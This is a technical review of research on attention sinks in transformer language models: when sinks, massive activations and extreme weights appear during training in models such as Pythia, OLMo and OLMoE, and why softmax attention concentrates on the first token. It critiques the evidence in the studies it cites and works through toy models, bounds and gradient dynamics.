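Gu and colleagues observed the onset of the attention sink in a Llama-type model with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps on a sample of 5 billion tokens, or about four passes over the same text. The sink appeared during the first pass, in the first tenth of training, and grew stronger from then on.

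Xu screened three larger models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, at checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model but lists nine, nine and eight. The shares of sink heads are shown below. The Pythia figure at 21 billion tokens comes from adding up Xu's counts for each layer.

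| Training tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | – | – |
| 6 billion | 10.9% | – | – |
| 20–23 billion | 29.7% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 52 billion | – | 0% | – |
| 80 billion | 46.1% | – | – |
| 104–117 billion | – | 7.4% | 42.2% |
| 264–300 billion | 57.8% | 70.3% | – |
| 419 billion | – | – | 50.8% |
| 1,350–1,677 billion | – | 80.9% | 71.5% |
| End of training, if later | – | 80.9% | 75.8% |

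Xu's text dates OLMo's first sink to 10 billion tokens, in layer 4, but Xu's tables show no sink head in any layer at 52 billion. Xu also finds that sink heads stay sinks, so one that formed at 10 billion tokens should still have been there at 52 billion. The tables are consistent with each other (the layer counts at 117 billion tokens add up to 19 of 256 heads, or 7.4 percent), so the better estimate for OLMo is between 52 and 117 billion tokens. That is still far later than in Pythia, where the first sinks appear between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

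*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examines how heads in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M change after their sinks form. It tracks a quantity based on the Kreiss constant, which describes how much repeatedly applying a matrix can temporarily amplify its input. In most sink heads, this quantity eventually collapses. The paper dates both sink formation and the collapse to when the relevant measure crosses half of its final value. By this rule, the sink formed before the collapse or at the same checkpoint in 202 of 213 heads, though many of these may be ties because there were only 13 checkpoints. The median over all heads did not cross the halfway point until 8.4 billion tokens, so attention heads keep changing well after the sinks first appear.

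### Where in the network they begin

Xu found no sink heads in layers 0 and 1 of any of the three models at any checkpoint. The first sink heads appeared in higher layers. In Pythia 1B, which has layers 0 to 15, they appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14. In OLMoE, they appeared in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13, and layer 2 had none until about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Xu concludes from this that sinks start in the middle of the network and spread outwards. This description fits OLMo poorly, because its first sink heads in the tables are in layers 3, 4 and 5, near the bottom. At the next checkpoint, every layer from 2 to 15 has them. In all three models, sinks first appear above the lowest layer that eventually acquires them.

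Xu also calls the absence of sinks in layers 0 and 1 an architectural floor, a limit that training cannot remove. Results from Gu and colleagues contradict this as a general rule. Gu and colleagues report a sink rate of 99.0 percent in LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 layers with the same number of heads in each. If the first two layers had no sinks, the rate could not exceed 93.75 percent, so most heads in those layers must have sinks by their measure.

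A simpler explanation is that a head can use the constant key only after an earlier layer has produced the large activations, and that layer differs between models. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) reports data that fit this explanation for Pythia 1B. The ratio of the largest activation to the median rises throughout training at the outputs of the fourth to fifteenth layers, but not at those of the first three. The fifth layer is the first that can read the fourth layer's output, and Xu found sinks in Pythia 1B only from the fifth layer upwards (layer 4 in Xu's numbering, which starts at zero).

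### Whether OLMo's sinks appeared suddenly

The share of sink heads in OLMo rose from 7.4 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70.3 percent at 264 billion. The two checkpoints are 70,000 steps apart, and the rise could have taken a few hundred of those steps or all of them. The 147 billion tokens between them equal about half of Pythia's entire training run. This gap is too wide to confirm Xu's description of the rise as a sharp phase transition, in contrast to gradual ramps in the other two models.

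The average speeds don't support the contrast between abrupt and gradual cases either. OLMo gained 62.9 percentage points over 147 billion tokens, or 0.43 points per billion. OLMoE, one of the gradual cases, gained 38.7 points between 20 and 104 billion tokens, or 0.46 per billion. Per training step, OLMoE was about twice as fast as OLMo. OLMo looks abrupt only on a logarithmic time axis, where it gained about 54 points for each doubling of the tokens and OLMoE gained about 16.

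Sparse checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden when most of it falls between two of them. Logarithmic spacing makes this worse for late changes, because the gaps grow during training. OLMo's attention sinks formed late, in a wide gap, while Pythia's formed early, where the gaps were narrower. More OLMo checkpoints between steps 56,000 and 126,000 would show how fast the change was, especially if researchers measured each head's average attention to the first token instead of counting heads above a cutoff.

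Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, reasoning that both models trained on the same corpus, DCLM. This is doubtful because *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) lists a different corpus, Dolma, for OLMo-1-7B, a larger model of the same family. The 1B model may also have used Dolma, so OLMo and OLMoE may differ in data as well as architecture. Even if they used the same corpus, OLMoE processed twice as many tokens per step and trained for 5.1 trillion tokens, compared with 3.0 trillion for OLMo. The comparison between Pythia and OLMo is meant to isolate the effect of the corpus, but those models also differ in architecture. OLMo, unlike Pythia, is a Llama-type model, and it has twice as many heads per layer. Both comparisons also use only one training run of each model.

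### Sinks and induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains the tokens A B and later another A, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B and raises the predicted probability that B comes next. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads as forming in a sudden transition early in training. Xu later concluded that attention sinks in OLMo and OLMoE don't form in the same transition, but after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as induction heads.

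Induction heads appear before attention sinks in OLMo, but the gap is smaller in other comparisons than in Xu's. Xu dates induction to the first checkpoint with at least three strong induction heads, which is at 23 billion tokens in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. Xu dates sinks to the first checkpoint at which half of all heads are sink heads, which is at 264 billion tokens in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE. The gap between these dates therefore runs from the beginning of induction to an advanced stage of sink formation.

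It is fairer to compare when each kind of head began to appear. In OLMo, the third induction head appeared by 23 billion tokens and the first sinks after 52 billion, so induction was earlier by a factor of at least 2.3. In OLMoE, the share of sink heads reached 10 percent at 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count for induction. Both kinds of head were already present at its earliest published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so which came first is unknown. In Pythia, both appear at the same checkpoint. The evidence that induction comes first therefore comes from a single run of OLMo.

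Three of Pythia 1B's early induction heads later became sink heads. By the end of training, switching them off no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the copying test.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows the order in more detail in a much smaller experiment, which trains a one-layer transformer on an artificial language. After most tokens, the next token depends only on the current one, so predicting it doesn't require attention. A few tokens are triggers, after which the model has to copy the token that came before the trigger. Attention to the start token began to rise as the model learned to copy. Error on both kinds of prediction was close to zero within 1,000 steps, but the sink kept strengthening until about step 100,000, and the start token's value vector kept shrinking.

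The one-layer model also formed its sink without any unusually large residual-stream vectors, which appeared only in models with at least three layers. So these vectors don't have to come before the sink, at least in a network this small.

### When the activations grow

Massive activations are absent from a newly initialised model. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked their growth in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For every layer, they divided the largest activation by the median across all tokens, averaged this ratio over ten texts and plotted it against the training step. Separation uses the sink token alone, so the two ratios are related but not interchangeable. At the end of training, the highest ratio was 83 in Pythia-14M, 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B and 3,200 in Pythia-12B.

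One formula with five adjustable parameters fits the curves of all 188 layers:

$$r(t) = K + A\,\log(u)\,e^{-\kappa u}, \qquad u = t_0 + \tau t.$$

In this formula, $t$ is the training step, $A$ sets the height of the curve, $K$ sets its baseline, $\tau$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift the time axis, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly the curve bends back down. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, averaged 0.984 and ranged from 0.931 in the smallest model to 0.996 in Pythia-1.4B.

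The curves have two typical shapes. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio rises quickly, peaks within the first 60,000 steps and then declines. In the middle layers, it climbs like a logarithm until training ends. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows how one equation can produce both:

$$u \log u = \frac{1}{\kappa}.$$

For $\kappa = 0.01$, the peak is at $u \approx 29.5$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the peak moves beyond the end of any finite run, so the run contains only the logarithmic climb.

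The formula fits the curves well, but it doesn't show when massive activations begin, because a logarithm rises steeply at first and then ever more slowly, with no distinct starting point. A high $R^2$ is also less surprising than it looks, because the curves are smooth and each is fitted with its own five parameters. Since the formula describes a ratio, it doesn't distinguish growth in the largest activation from a decline in the median. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues expect the ratio in the middle layers to keep rising with further training, but the 51M model shows that the activation itself could be falling even as the ratio rises.

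### Sinks, large norms and compression

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connect the circuit to a phenomenon that researchers had studied separately: in the middle layers, the vectors of a text's tokens lie close to a single direction. To measure this compression, they stack the vectors into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$ and compute an entropy:

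$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

The entropy is low when one direction accounts for most of the matrix. A single very long vector is enough to cause this. If $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, then

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

If 99 ordinary tokens have length 1 and the first token has length 10, then by this bound at least 50 percent of the total lies in one direction. If the first token has length 100, at least 99 percent does.

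Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the entropy, the sink rate and the length of the first token's vector in Pythia models with 410 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Changes in all three were visible around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and persisted for the rest of training. Gu and colleagues found a similar onset in their small model.

The simultaneity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two checkpoints in the analysis are steps 1 and 1,000, and any changes between them appear to happen at once. Pythia has nine more public checkpoints in that interval, at powers of two from step 2 to step 512. The measurements over training also use only one prompt, a school mathematics problem. Compression has no separate starting point, because the inequality guarantees it once the first token's vector is long enough.

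No such inequality ties the sink to the vector's length, so their joint appearance is more informative. They are also less closely linked. From layer to layer in trained models, changes in the vector's length correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy, but at only 0.58 with changes in the sink rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues likewise found, in experiments with different training settings, that the size of the massive activations varies largely independently of the share of sink heads. Knowing when one appears during training is therefore not enough to date the other.

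### When the extreme weights appear

The weights have the thinnest record. Ding took the attention output and feed-forward matrices of Pythia-70M, about 14 million weights in all, and fitted a Weibull distribution to the middle 80 percent of their magnitudes. In this distribution, the probability of a weight larger than $x$ is

$$P(|w| > x) = e^{-(x/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape. Extending the fitted curve beyond the middle 80 percent shows how many large weights to expect if the extremes followed the same pattern as the rest. Ding plots the result for steps 1, 1,000, 5,000 and 143,000.

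At step 1, the largest weights matched the prediction. By step 5,000, one weight had reached about 1.0, which is 9.8 times the 99th percentile and has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ under the fitted curve. At the end of training, the largest weight was 1.2, or 14.3 times the 99th percentile, with a probability of about $10^{-45}$. The bulk of the distribution kept nearly the same shape throughout.

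The ratio exaggerates the later growth here as well. After step 5,000, the largest weight grew by about 20 percent, while its ratio to the 99th percentile grew by 46 percent. Dividing the largest weight by this ratio gives a 99th percentile of about 0.102 at step 5,000 and 0.084 at the end, so roughly half of the increase in the ratio came from the other large weights shrinking. Most of the outlier's own growth happened in the first 3.5 percent of training.

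These figures show when an extreme weight appeared, but that weight may not be a working part of the circuit. Size alone doesn't identify a super weight, and the analysis doesn't include a test of the model with the largest entry removed. Ding found isolated outliers in all eight trained models with the necessary data, so Pythia-70M is not unusual in having them, but it is unknown whether the time at which they appear is typical.

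### The parts on one timeline

The table puts the usable dates together. Each row gives the last checkpoint without the feature and the first one with it.

| Feature | Model | Source | Absent at | Present at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sinks | 60M Llama-type model | Gu and colleagues | 1 billion tokens | 2 billion |
| Attention sinks | Pythia 1B | Xu | 1.1 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Attention sinks | OLMo 1B | Xu | 52 billion | 117 billion |
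| Attention sinks | OLMoE 1B-7B | Xu | no earlier checkpoint | 20 billion |
| Sinks, long first-token vector and compression | Pythia 410M, 6.9B and 12B | Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | 0.002 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Extreme weight | Pythia-70M | Ding | 0.002 billion | 10.5 billion |

In Pythia, every part of the circuit is present by about 10 billion tokens, or 3.5 percent of training. The intervals overlap and come from models of different sizes, so they do not show whether the weights, the activations or the attention changed first. OLMo's much later date is also unexplained and could reflect the data, the architecture, the training settings or chance.

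Dating all three parts in a single run would avoid these problems. None of the studies above does so, but two come close. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained a model with the Pythia-410M architecture on 15 billion tokens and examined 56 checkpoints. Attention to the first token rose during training, as did the size of the largest activations, which went from 8.7 to 320 on average across layers. They describe the two as emerging together, but they give no onset dates and did not track the weights. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* measured activations and the norms of the leading channels' writer weights every 50 steps in a 51M model. That is often enough to show which of the two came first, but these regular measurements did not include attention.

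## Why attention settles on the first token

The checkpoints show when attention sinks appear but not why attention concentrates on a single token. Most explanations start from the softmax constraint, which requires a head's attention weights to sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this condition "attention underload".

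Many heads are in this condition only part of the time. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* gives the example of head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B. On computer code, the head attends to various tokens, and setting its output to zero clearly worsens the model's predictions. Doing the same on Wikipedia prose, where the head attends to the first token, changes very little.

A head that attends almost entirely to one token can add nothing only if that token's value vector is small. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound. If the sink receives at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

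$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink receives 97 percent of the attention, ordinary value vectors have length 11, and the output is no longer than 0.1, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.44 long. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues also found sinks that are not idle. These sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and add the same vector to every token.

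The bound describes a trained head. Before training, the first token's value vector is about as long as any other, so training has to shrink that vector and direct attention to the token.

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* studies this process in the small artificial language described above, called the Bigram-Backcopy task. The language has 64 characters, takes the frequencies of its character pairs from a Shakespeare text and begins every sequence with a special start token. The triggers are "t", "e" and the space, so after "he", for example, the model has to copy the "h".

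The model has one attention head and one feed-forward part. Without the feed-forward part, the trained model's predictions no longer reflect the pair frequencies, but it still copies better than chance. Removing the head instead stops the copying and leaves the other predictions unaffected, so the head is needed only at triggers. At most other characters, it attends to the start token, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence.

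The head uses the characters' value vectors for copying, so shrinking every value vector would not solve the problem. The start token's value vector can shrink without harming the copying because that token holds no character to copy.

### How attention and the value vector reinforce each other

The paper analyses a simplified model at a stage when the feed-forward part already predicts the correct probabilities $p$ after every character that is not a trigger. Let $a$ be the head's attention to the start token, $\beta$ the start token's value vector and $m$ the average value vector of the other tokens. The model's predicted probabilities are then

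$$q = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + a\beta + (1-a)m\big).$$

The prediction was right before the head added anything, so the head can only do harm, unless it adds the same amount to the score of every possible next character, which the softmax ignores. The start token has an attention score $\alpha$ and the $M$ other tokens have scores of zero, so $a = e^{\alpha}/(e^{\alpha}+M)$. For one such character, leaving out a factor for how often it occurs, the paper's gradient equations simplify to

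$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = a(1-a)\sum_k (p_k-q_k)(\beta_k-m_k), \qquad \frac{d\beta_k}{dt} = a\,(p_k-q_k).$$

In the first equation, the score $\alpha$ rises when the other tokens' values contribute more to the prediction error than the start token's value does. In the second, $\beta$ changes to reduce the error, at a rate proportional to the attention the start token receives. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) derives the same dependence on attention for a standard attention module.

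A small example shows both effects. Suppose the next character is X half the time and Y half the time, and each value vector is described by how much it favours X over Y. The start token begins with half of the attention, and its value favours X by 1. On average, the other tokens' values favour X by 2 in half of the texts (type A) and Y by 2 in the rest (type B). The table shows three gradient updates with a step size of 4, averaged over both types of text.

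| Updates | Attention to the start token | Start token's value | Predicted probability of X, type A | Predicted probability of X, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The increase in the start token's attention score and the decrease in its value reinforce each other. If the token's value were already zero, the first update would raise its attention score by 0.46 instead of 0.34. If the token began with only 10 percent of the attention, the first update would reduce its value by 0.01 instead of 0.39. The value of a token that already receives some attention therefore shrinks faster, which makes attending to it less harmful.

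### Where the loop stops

Unlike this example, the paper's simplified model treats the mix of other tokens as the same in every text, which affects the end point. The gradients then vanish whenever $a\beta + (1-a)m$ has the same entry for every possible next character. This can happen at any level of attention to the start token if that token's value vector cancels the average of the others. If every text in the example were of type A, the start token could learn to favour Y, and no strong sink would be needed. The paper acknowledges that its stable states do not require a high attention score, although trained models end up with one.

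When the mix varies between texts, one fixed vector can't cancel every mix. The error then disappears only as attention to the start token approaches one and that token's value vector favours no character over another. This may be why the trained models form strong sinks even though the simplified theory doesn't require them.

Progress towards that limit is slow. Once the value vector is harmless, both the remaining error and the sensitivity of attention to the score shrink like $e^{-\alpha}$, so

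$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \propto e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad \alpha(t) \approx \tfrac12 \log t.$$

The attention left for the other tokens then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, so halving it takes four times as much training. The loop therefore slows gradually, and attention keeps concentrating on the first token long after the loss has stopped improving noticeably.

In the one-layer model trained on the full task, the score did grow roughly logarithmically between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then grew faster than the theory predicts before levelling off around step 100,000. The theory assumes plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, whereas the experiment used Adam. However, sinks also formed in a three-layer model trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

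Another experiment replaced the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to sum to one. The model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps, but attention to the start token didn't grow and its value vector didn't shrink. This is good evidence that the softmax constraint drives the loop in the toy model.

The value vector is less certain to shrink. In a simulation of the simplified model with a trainable feed-forward part, the start token's value settled at a substantial constant vector. It approached zero only when the model also had a trainable output matrix. A constant vector can be harmless if the feed-forward part learns to compensate for it.

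### How much of the loop appears in real pretraining

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* also looks for the loop in OLMo-7B, at checkpoints every 500 steps up to step 10,000 and at wider intervals up to step 449,000. The main measurements cover layer 24 and a single prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The paper repeats them on 128 Wikipedia excerpts of eight tokens each.

On the main prompt, attention to the sink tokens (the first token and the full stop) rose quickly at the start of training and then stayed between 90 and 100 percent. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of the sink tokens became much smaller than the rest. The sink tokens' vectors shrank mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the sink's attention score was still rising.

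The final state also matches the theory, which predicts that all tokens for which the head is not useful will give the sink nearly the same score. In the paper's test, 128 different tokens were appended to the prompt, and their scores for the first token varied little. However, the paper describes the evidence for logarithmic growth of the score in the language model as inconclusive.

These observations are consistent with the loop but don't establish it in OLMo, because nobody changed one side of the loop to see whether the other changed too. A third factor, such as the first token's growing activation, could change both its key and its value. The evidence for cause and effect comes from the toy model. A direct test would hold the first token's value vector at its initial length during pretraining and measure whether attention still concentrated there.

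*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested trained models by setting the first token's small value vector to zero in heads that gave that token more than 75 percent of their attention. The paper concludes that the vector carries no useful information in those heads. Gating, which lets a head reduce its output directly, weakens the sink. In the gated model that *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* examines, attention to the first token stayed much lower throughout training.

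### Why the first token wins

The loop would work with any token that most other tokens can attend to and whose value vector isn't needed for anything else. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, so the loss at every later position can influence its key and value. Its query has no effect, because the first token can attend only to itself and a softmax over one entry is always one. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) finds that this query's gradient is exactly zero.

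Visibility alone does not make the first token a sink. When *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* removed the start token from the toy language, triggers and delimiters became the sinks instead of the first character. The head needs an ordinary first character's value for copying, and a one-layer model has no earlier layer that could replace it with something constant. By contrast, in OLMo-7B, which was also trained without a start token, the first token becomes a sink whatever word it is, even when the prompt's words are shuffled. A deep model can overwrite the first token's content with massive activations in its early layers, which makes the token constant and expendable.

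To do that, the early layers have to recognise which token is first. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple model of the signal they could use. Suppose that all value vectors have length one and the same cosine $c$ with a common direction, but otherwise point in random directions. If a token spreads its attention with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

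$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

The sum is one for the first token, which attends only to itself, and $1/n$ for a token that attends evenly to $n$ tokens. Averaging therefore shortens the output of later tokens. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with no start token in the input, the average length was 0.87 for the first token, 0.82 for the second, 0.63 for the seventeenth and 0.59 for the sixty-fifth. The length falls only slightly between the first and second tokens, and most of the drop occurs within about sixteen tokens.

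Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed the same special token at a fixed position in every pretraining text. The special token became the attention sink when it was at position 2, but the first token was the sink when the special token was at about position 16. A token with the same content in every text can therefore displace the first token as the sink, but only from a position close to the start.

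Visibility explains little of the change between the two positions. In a text of 512 tokens, moving the special token from position 2 to position 16 hides it from only 14 more tokens, less than 3 percent of the text. A better explanation may be that a token at position 16 averages over many others and so loses the clean signal that the early layers can detect. Another possibility is that the 15 tokens before it also need a sink, and if the model has to build one for them at the first position, later tokens can use it too.

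The image generator SD3 has no causal mask, so its first position has no such advantage. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the first position was the strongest sink in SD3 in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases.

### Start tokens and competing gradients

Many developers put a special start token at the beginning of every text, so the first position has the same content from the outset. Peng and colleagues tested how much trained models rely on this token by leaving it out of the input. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate fell only from 93.7 to 89.4 percent, and it barely changed from the third layer upwards. In Mistral-7B, the sink rate fell from 87.5 to 1.9 percent.

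A first-token sink can depend on the learned start token in one model and on position in another. Peng and colleagues attribute this difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can no longer attend directly to the beginning of the text. They did not test this explanation by training models with and without a sliding window.

They also trained models of about 1.4 billion parameters with and without a start token. After 20 billion training tokens, the sink rate was 36.3 percent with the start token and 10.3 percent without. After 100 billion, it was 76.6 percent with the start token and 79.9 percent without. The start token seems to make the sink form sooner, but not make it stronger in the end.

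To explain this, Peng and colleagues divide the gradient at the first position into two parts. One turns the position into a sink, and the other improves its prediction of the next token. With a start token, the model only has to learn one fixed distribution there, which is how often each token begins a text. It learns this quickly, so the prediction part soon fades. Without a start token, the prediction depends on the first word, so the position's representation must carry information about that word, yet to act as a sink it must stay the same whatever the word is. Peng and colleagues argue that this conflict delays the sink, but they did not measure the two parts of the gradient separately.

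The timing evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each result comes from one run. A slightly larger baseline with a start token reached sink rates of 54.1, 68.0 and 33.2 percent after 20 billion tokens at three learning rates. Changing the learning rate alone moved the sink rate by up to 35 points, more than the 26-point gap between the runs with and without a start token.

Peng and colleagues then tried two ways of forming the sink faster. The first leaves the prediction at the start token out of the loss, which removes the competing gradient. The second, called Force-sink Masking, reserves 16 of the 2,048 channels for the first position and the rest for all other positions, so the early layers don't have to learn to distinguish the first token from the others. The table gives the sink rates after 20 billion training tokens, at the usual threshold of 0.3 and a stricter one of 0.4.

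| Learning rate | Threshold | Baseline | No loss at the start token | Force-sink Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.3 | 54% | 51% | 72% |
| 0.0004 | 0.3 | 68% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.0005 | 0.3 | 33% | 57% | 77% |
| 0.0003 | 0.4 | 23% | 39% | 61% |
| 0.0004 | 0.4 | 42% | 45% | 66% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4 | 12% | 48% | 69% |

Force-sink Masking raised the sink rate in every comparison, which supports the idea that making the first position easy to recognise makes the sink form faster. The masking also kept residual stream vectors much shorter than in the baseline, so a strong sink does not require massive activations.

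Removing the competing loss had a less consistent effect. At the usual threshold, it lowered the sink rate at two of the three learning rates. At the stricter threshold, it raised the rate at all three, so more heads had a very strong sink. The sink also began only at layer 6, which lowers the average over all layers. After 100 billion tokens, the rate was 72 percent, compared with 86 percent for the baseline. If the competing gradient were the main obstacle, removing it should have helped more reliably.

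### What a proof of necessity can explain

These experiments leave open whether a softmax model needs a sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that it does for one kind of task. The task imitates heads that act only when a signal is present, such as a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

In each sequence, one token at a random position is the trigger. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. Three coordinates in each token's vector mark it as the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other coordinates are random, except in the start token, where they are zero.

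The one-layer theorem concerns a model's worst error over all possible inputs. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that if a softmax model's worst error is below $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every position except the trigger puts at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the start token.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an ordinary position gives a fixed share of its attention to other ordinary tokens. Its output must still be almost zero, so the value matrix has to map those tokens to almost zero. Take two sequences, each made up of the start token, one ordinary token and the trigger, that differ only in the content of the ordinary token. The correct averages are different, but the value matrix has erased the difference between the ordinary tokens, so the model can't get both averages right.

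This is the same conflict as in the Bigram-Backcopy task, where the head needs the characters' values at triggers but must avoid them elsewhere. Because the content is random, the head also can't use one fixed value vector to cancel the average of the others, as it could in the simplified theory.

For models with several layers, the result guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. In Ran-Milo's experiments with four-layer models with four heads per layer, some heads had no sink. The proof also depends on how softmax normalises attention. With ReLU attention, a single layer can solve the task exactly without attending to the start token.

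Attraction to the first token may also arise without softmax. Mamba models carry information forward in a running state instead of using softmax attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that in one such model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, the first token's share of an attention-like measure grows with depth and dominates the final layers. Ran-Milo, by contrast, cites Mamba as an architecture without sinks.

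The theorem implies only that a sink must exist by the time the worst error in a training run falls below $\eta$. While the error is above $\eta$, the model may or may not have a sink. The theorem doesn't establish how large $\eta$ is in practice, and language models never get close to zero error on every possible text. It also doesn't show which weights change first, how fast attention concentrates, or which of several valid solutions training will find. Ran-Milo leaves that last question to future work.

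The theorem also does not explain why attention settles on the first token in a model such as OLMo-7B. In Ran-Milo's task, the start token has its own marker and no content, so the inputs already include the constant token that a deep model without a start token has to construct.

Training can also favour concentrated attention when the task does not require it. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) studies a minimal model that multiplies a value matrix by the output of a softmax. Gradient descent drove nearly all the weight onto one entry with a logistic loss, the kind that language models use. This did not happen with a squared-error loss, or when a sigmoid replaced the softmax. A sink in a language model could therefore form because the task requires it, because gradient descent tends to concentrate attention, or for both reasons.

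## Why the first token's activations become so large

In a pre-norm model, the size of a token's vector has little effect on what the next layer computes, and attention to the first token hardly increases once that token's largest activation reaches the hundreds. Yet the largest activation is 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, and Sun, Chen and colleagues report one of more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B.

The first token's activations may become so large because of the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes the gradients. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao argue that an attention sink concentrates gradients on the first token, and that large activations weaken those gradients before they reach earlier layers.

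### How a sink gathers gradients

The backward pass starts at the loss and goes through the model's operations in reverse order, working out how a small change in each intermediate value would change the loss. For one attention head, let $y_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj} v_j$ be the output at token $t$, and let $u_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A small change $\delta$ in the value vector $v_s$ changes $y_t$ by $A_{ts}\,\delta$ at every token from $s$ onwards, and each of these changes alters the loss by $A_{ts}\,u_t \cdot \delta$. Adding them up gives

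$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{ts}\, u_t.$$

The attention weights that carry a token's value vector forward to later tokens also carry those tokens' gradients back to it. A token that many later tokens attend to therefore collects gradients from all of them. Chen, Lin and Yao call this concentration of gradients a gradient sink.

Suppose that 1,000 later tokens each give the first token 90 percent of their attention, and that every gradient $u_t$ has length 1. If all these gradients pointed in the same direction, their weighted sum would have length 900. If their directions were unrelated, most of them would cancel and the length would be about 28. Even a small shared component of length 0.1 in each gradient, with the rest unrelated, would raise this to about 94. The other tokens share the remaining 10 percent of the attention, so each receives a total weight of only 0.1 on average,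 which limits the gradient on its value vector to a length of 0.1.

### How RMSNorm weakens them

The head computes its value vectors from the normalised copy of the residual stream, so the gradient has to pass back through RMSNorm. If a token's vector $h$ is ten times larger, a given change to it alters the normalised copy $\tilde h$ only a tenth as much, and the loss is a tenth as sensitive to that change. Differentiating the RMSNorm formula gives the part of the gradient that returns through the normalisation:

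$$\nabla_h L = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{n\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)^2}\right) D\,\nabla_{\tilde h} L,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the learned gains $g_i$. Its length therefore has an upper bound:

$$\|\nabla_h L\| \le \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\,\|\nabla_{\tilde h} L\|.$$

To continue the example, suppose that a gradient of length 94 reaches the normalised copy of the token's activations, that all gains are 1 and that the token has 4,096 channels. If every channel has a magnitude of about 1, a gradient of length up to 94 can pass back through the normalisation. If one channel grows to 1,000 and the others stay the same, the RMS rises to 15.7 and the limit falls to about 6. Lowering the limit to 1 would take an RMS of 94, or a single channel at about 6,000. Unlike the effect on attention, this reduction in the gradient does not level off as the activations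 grow, so it could explain why they reach the thousands.

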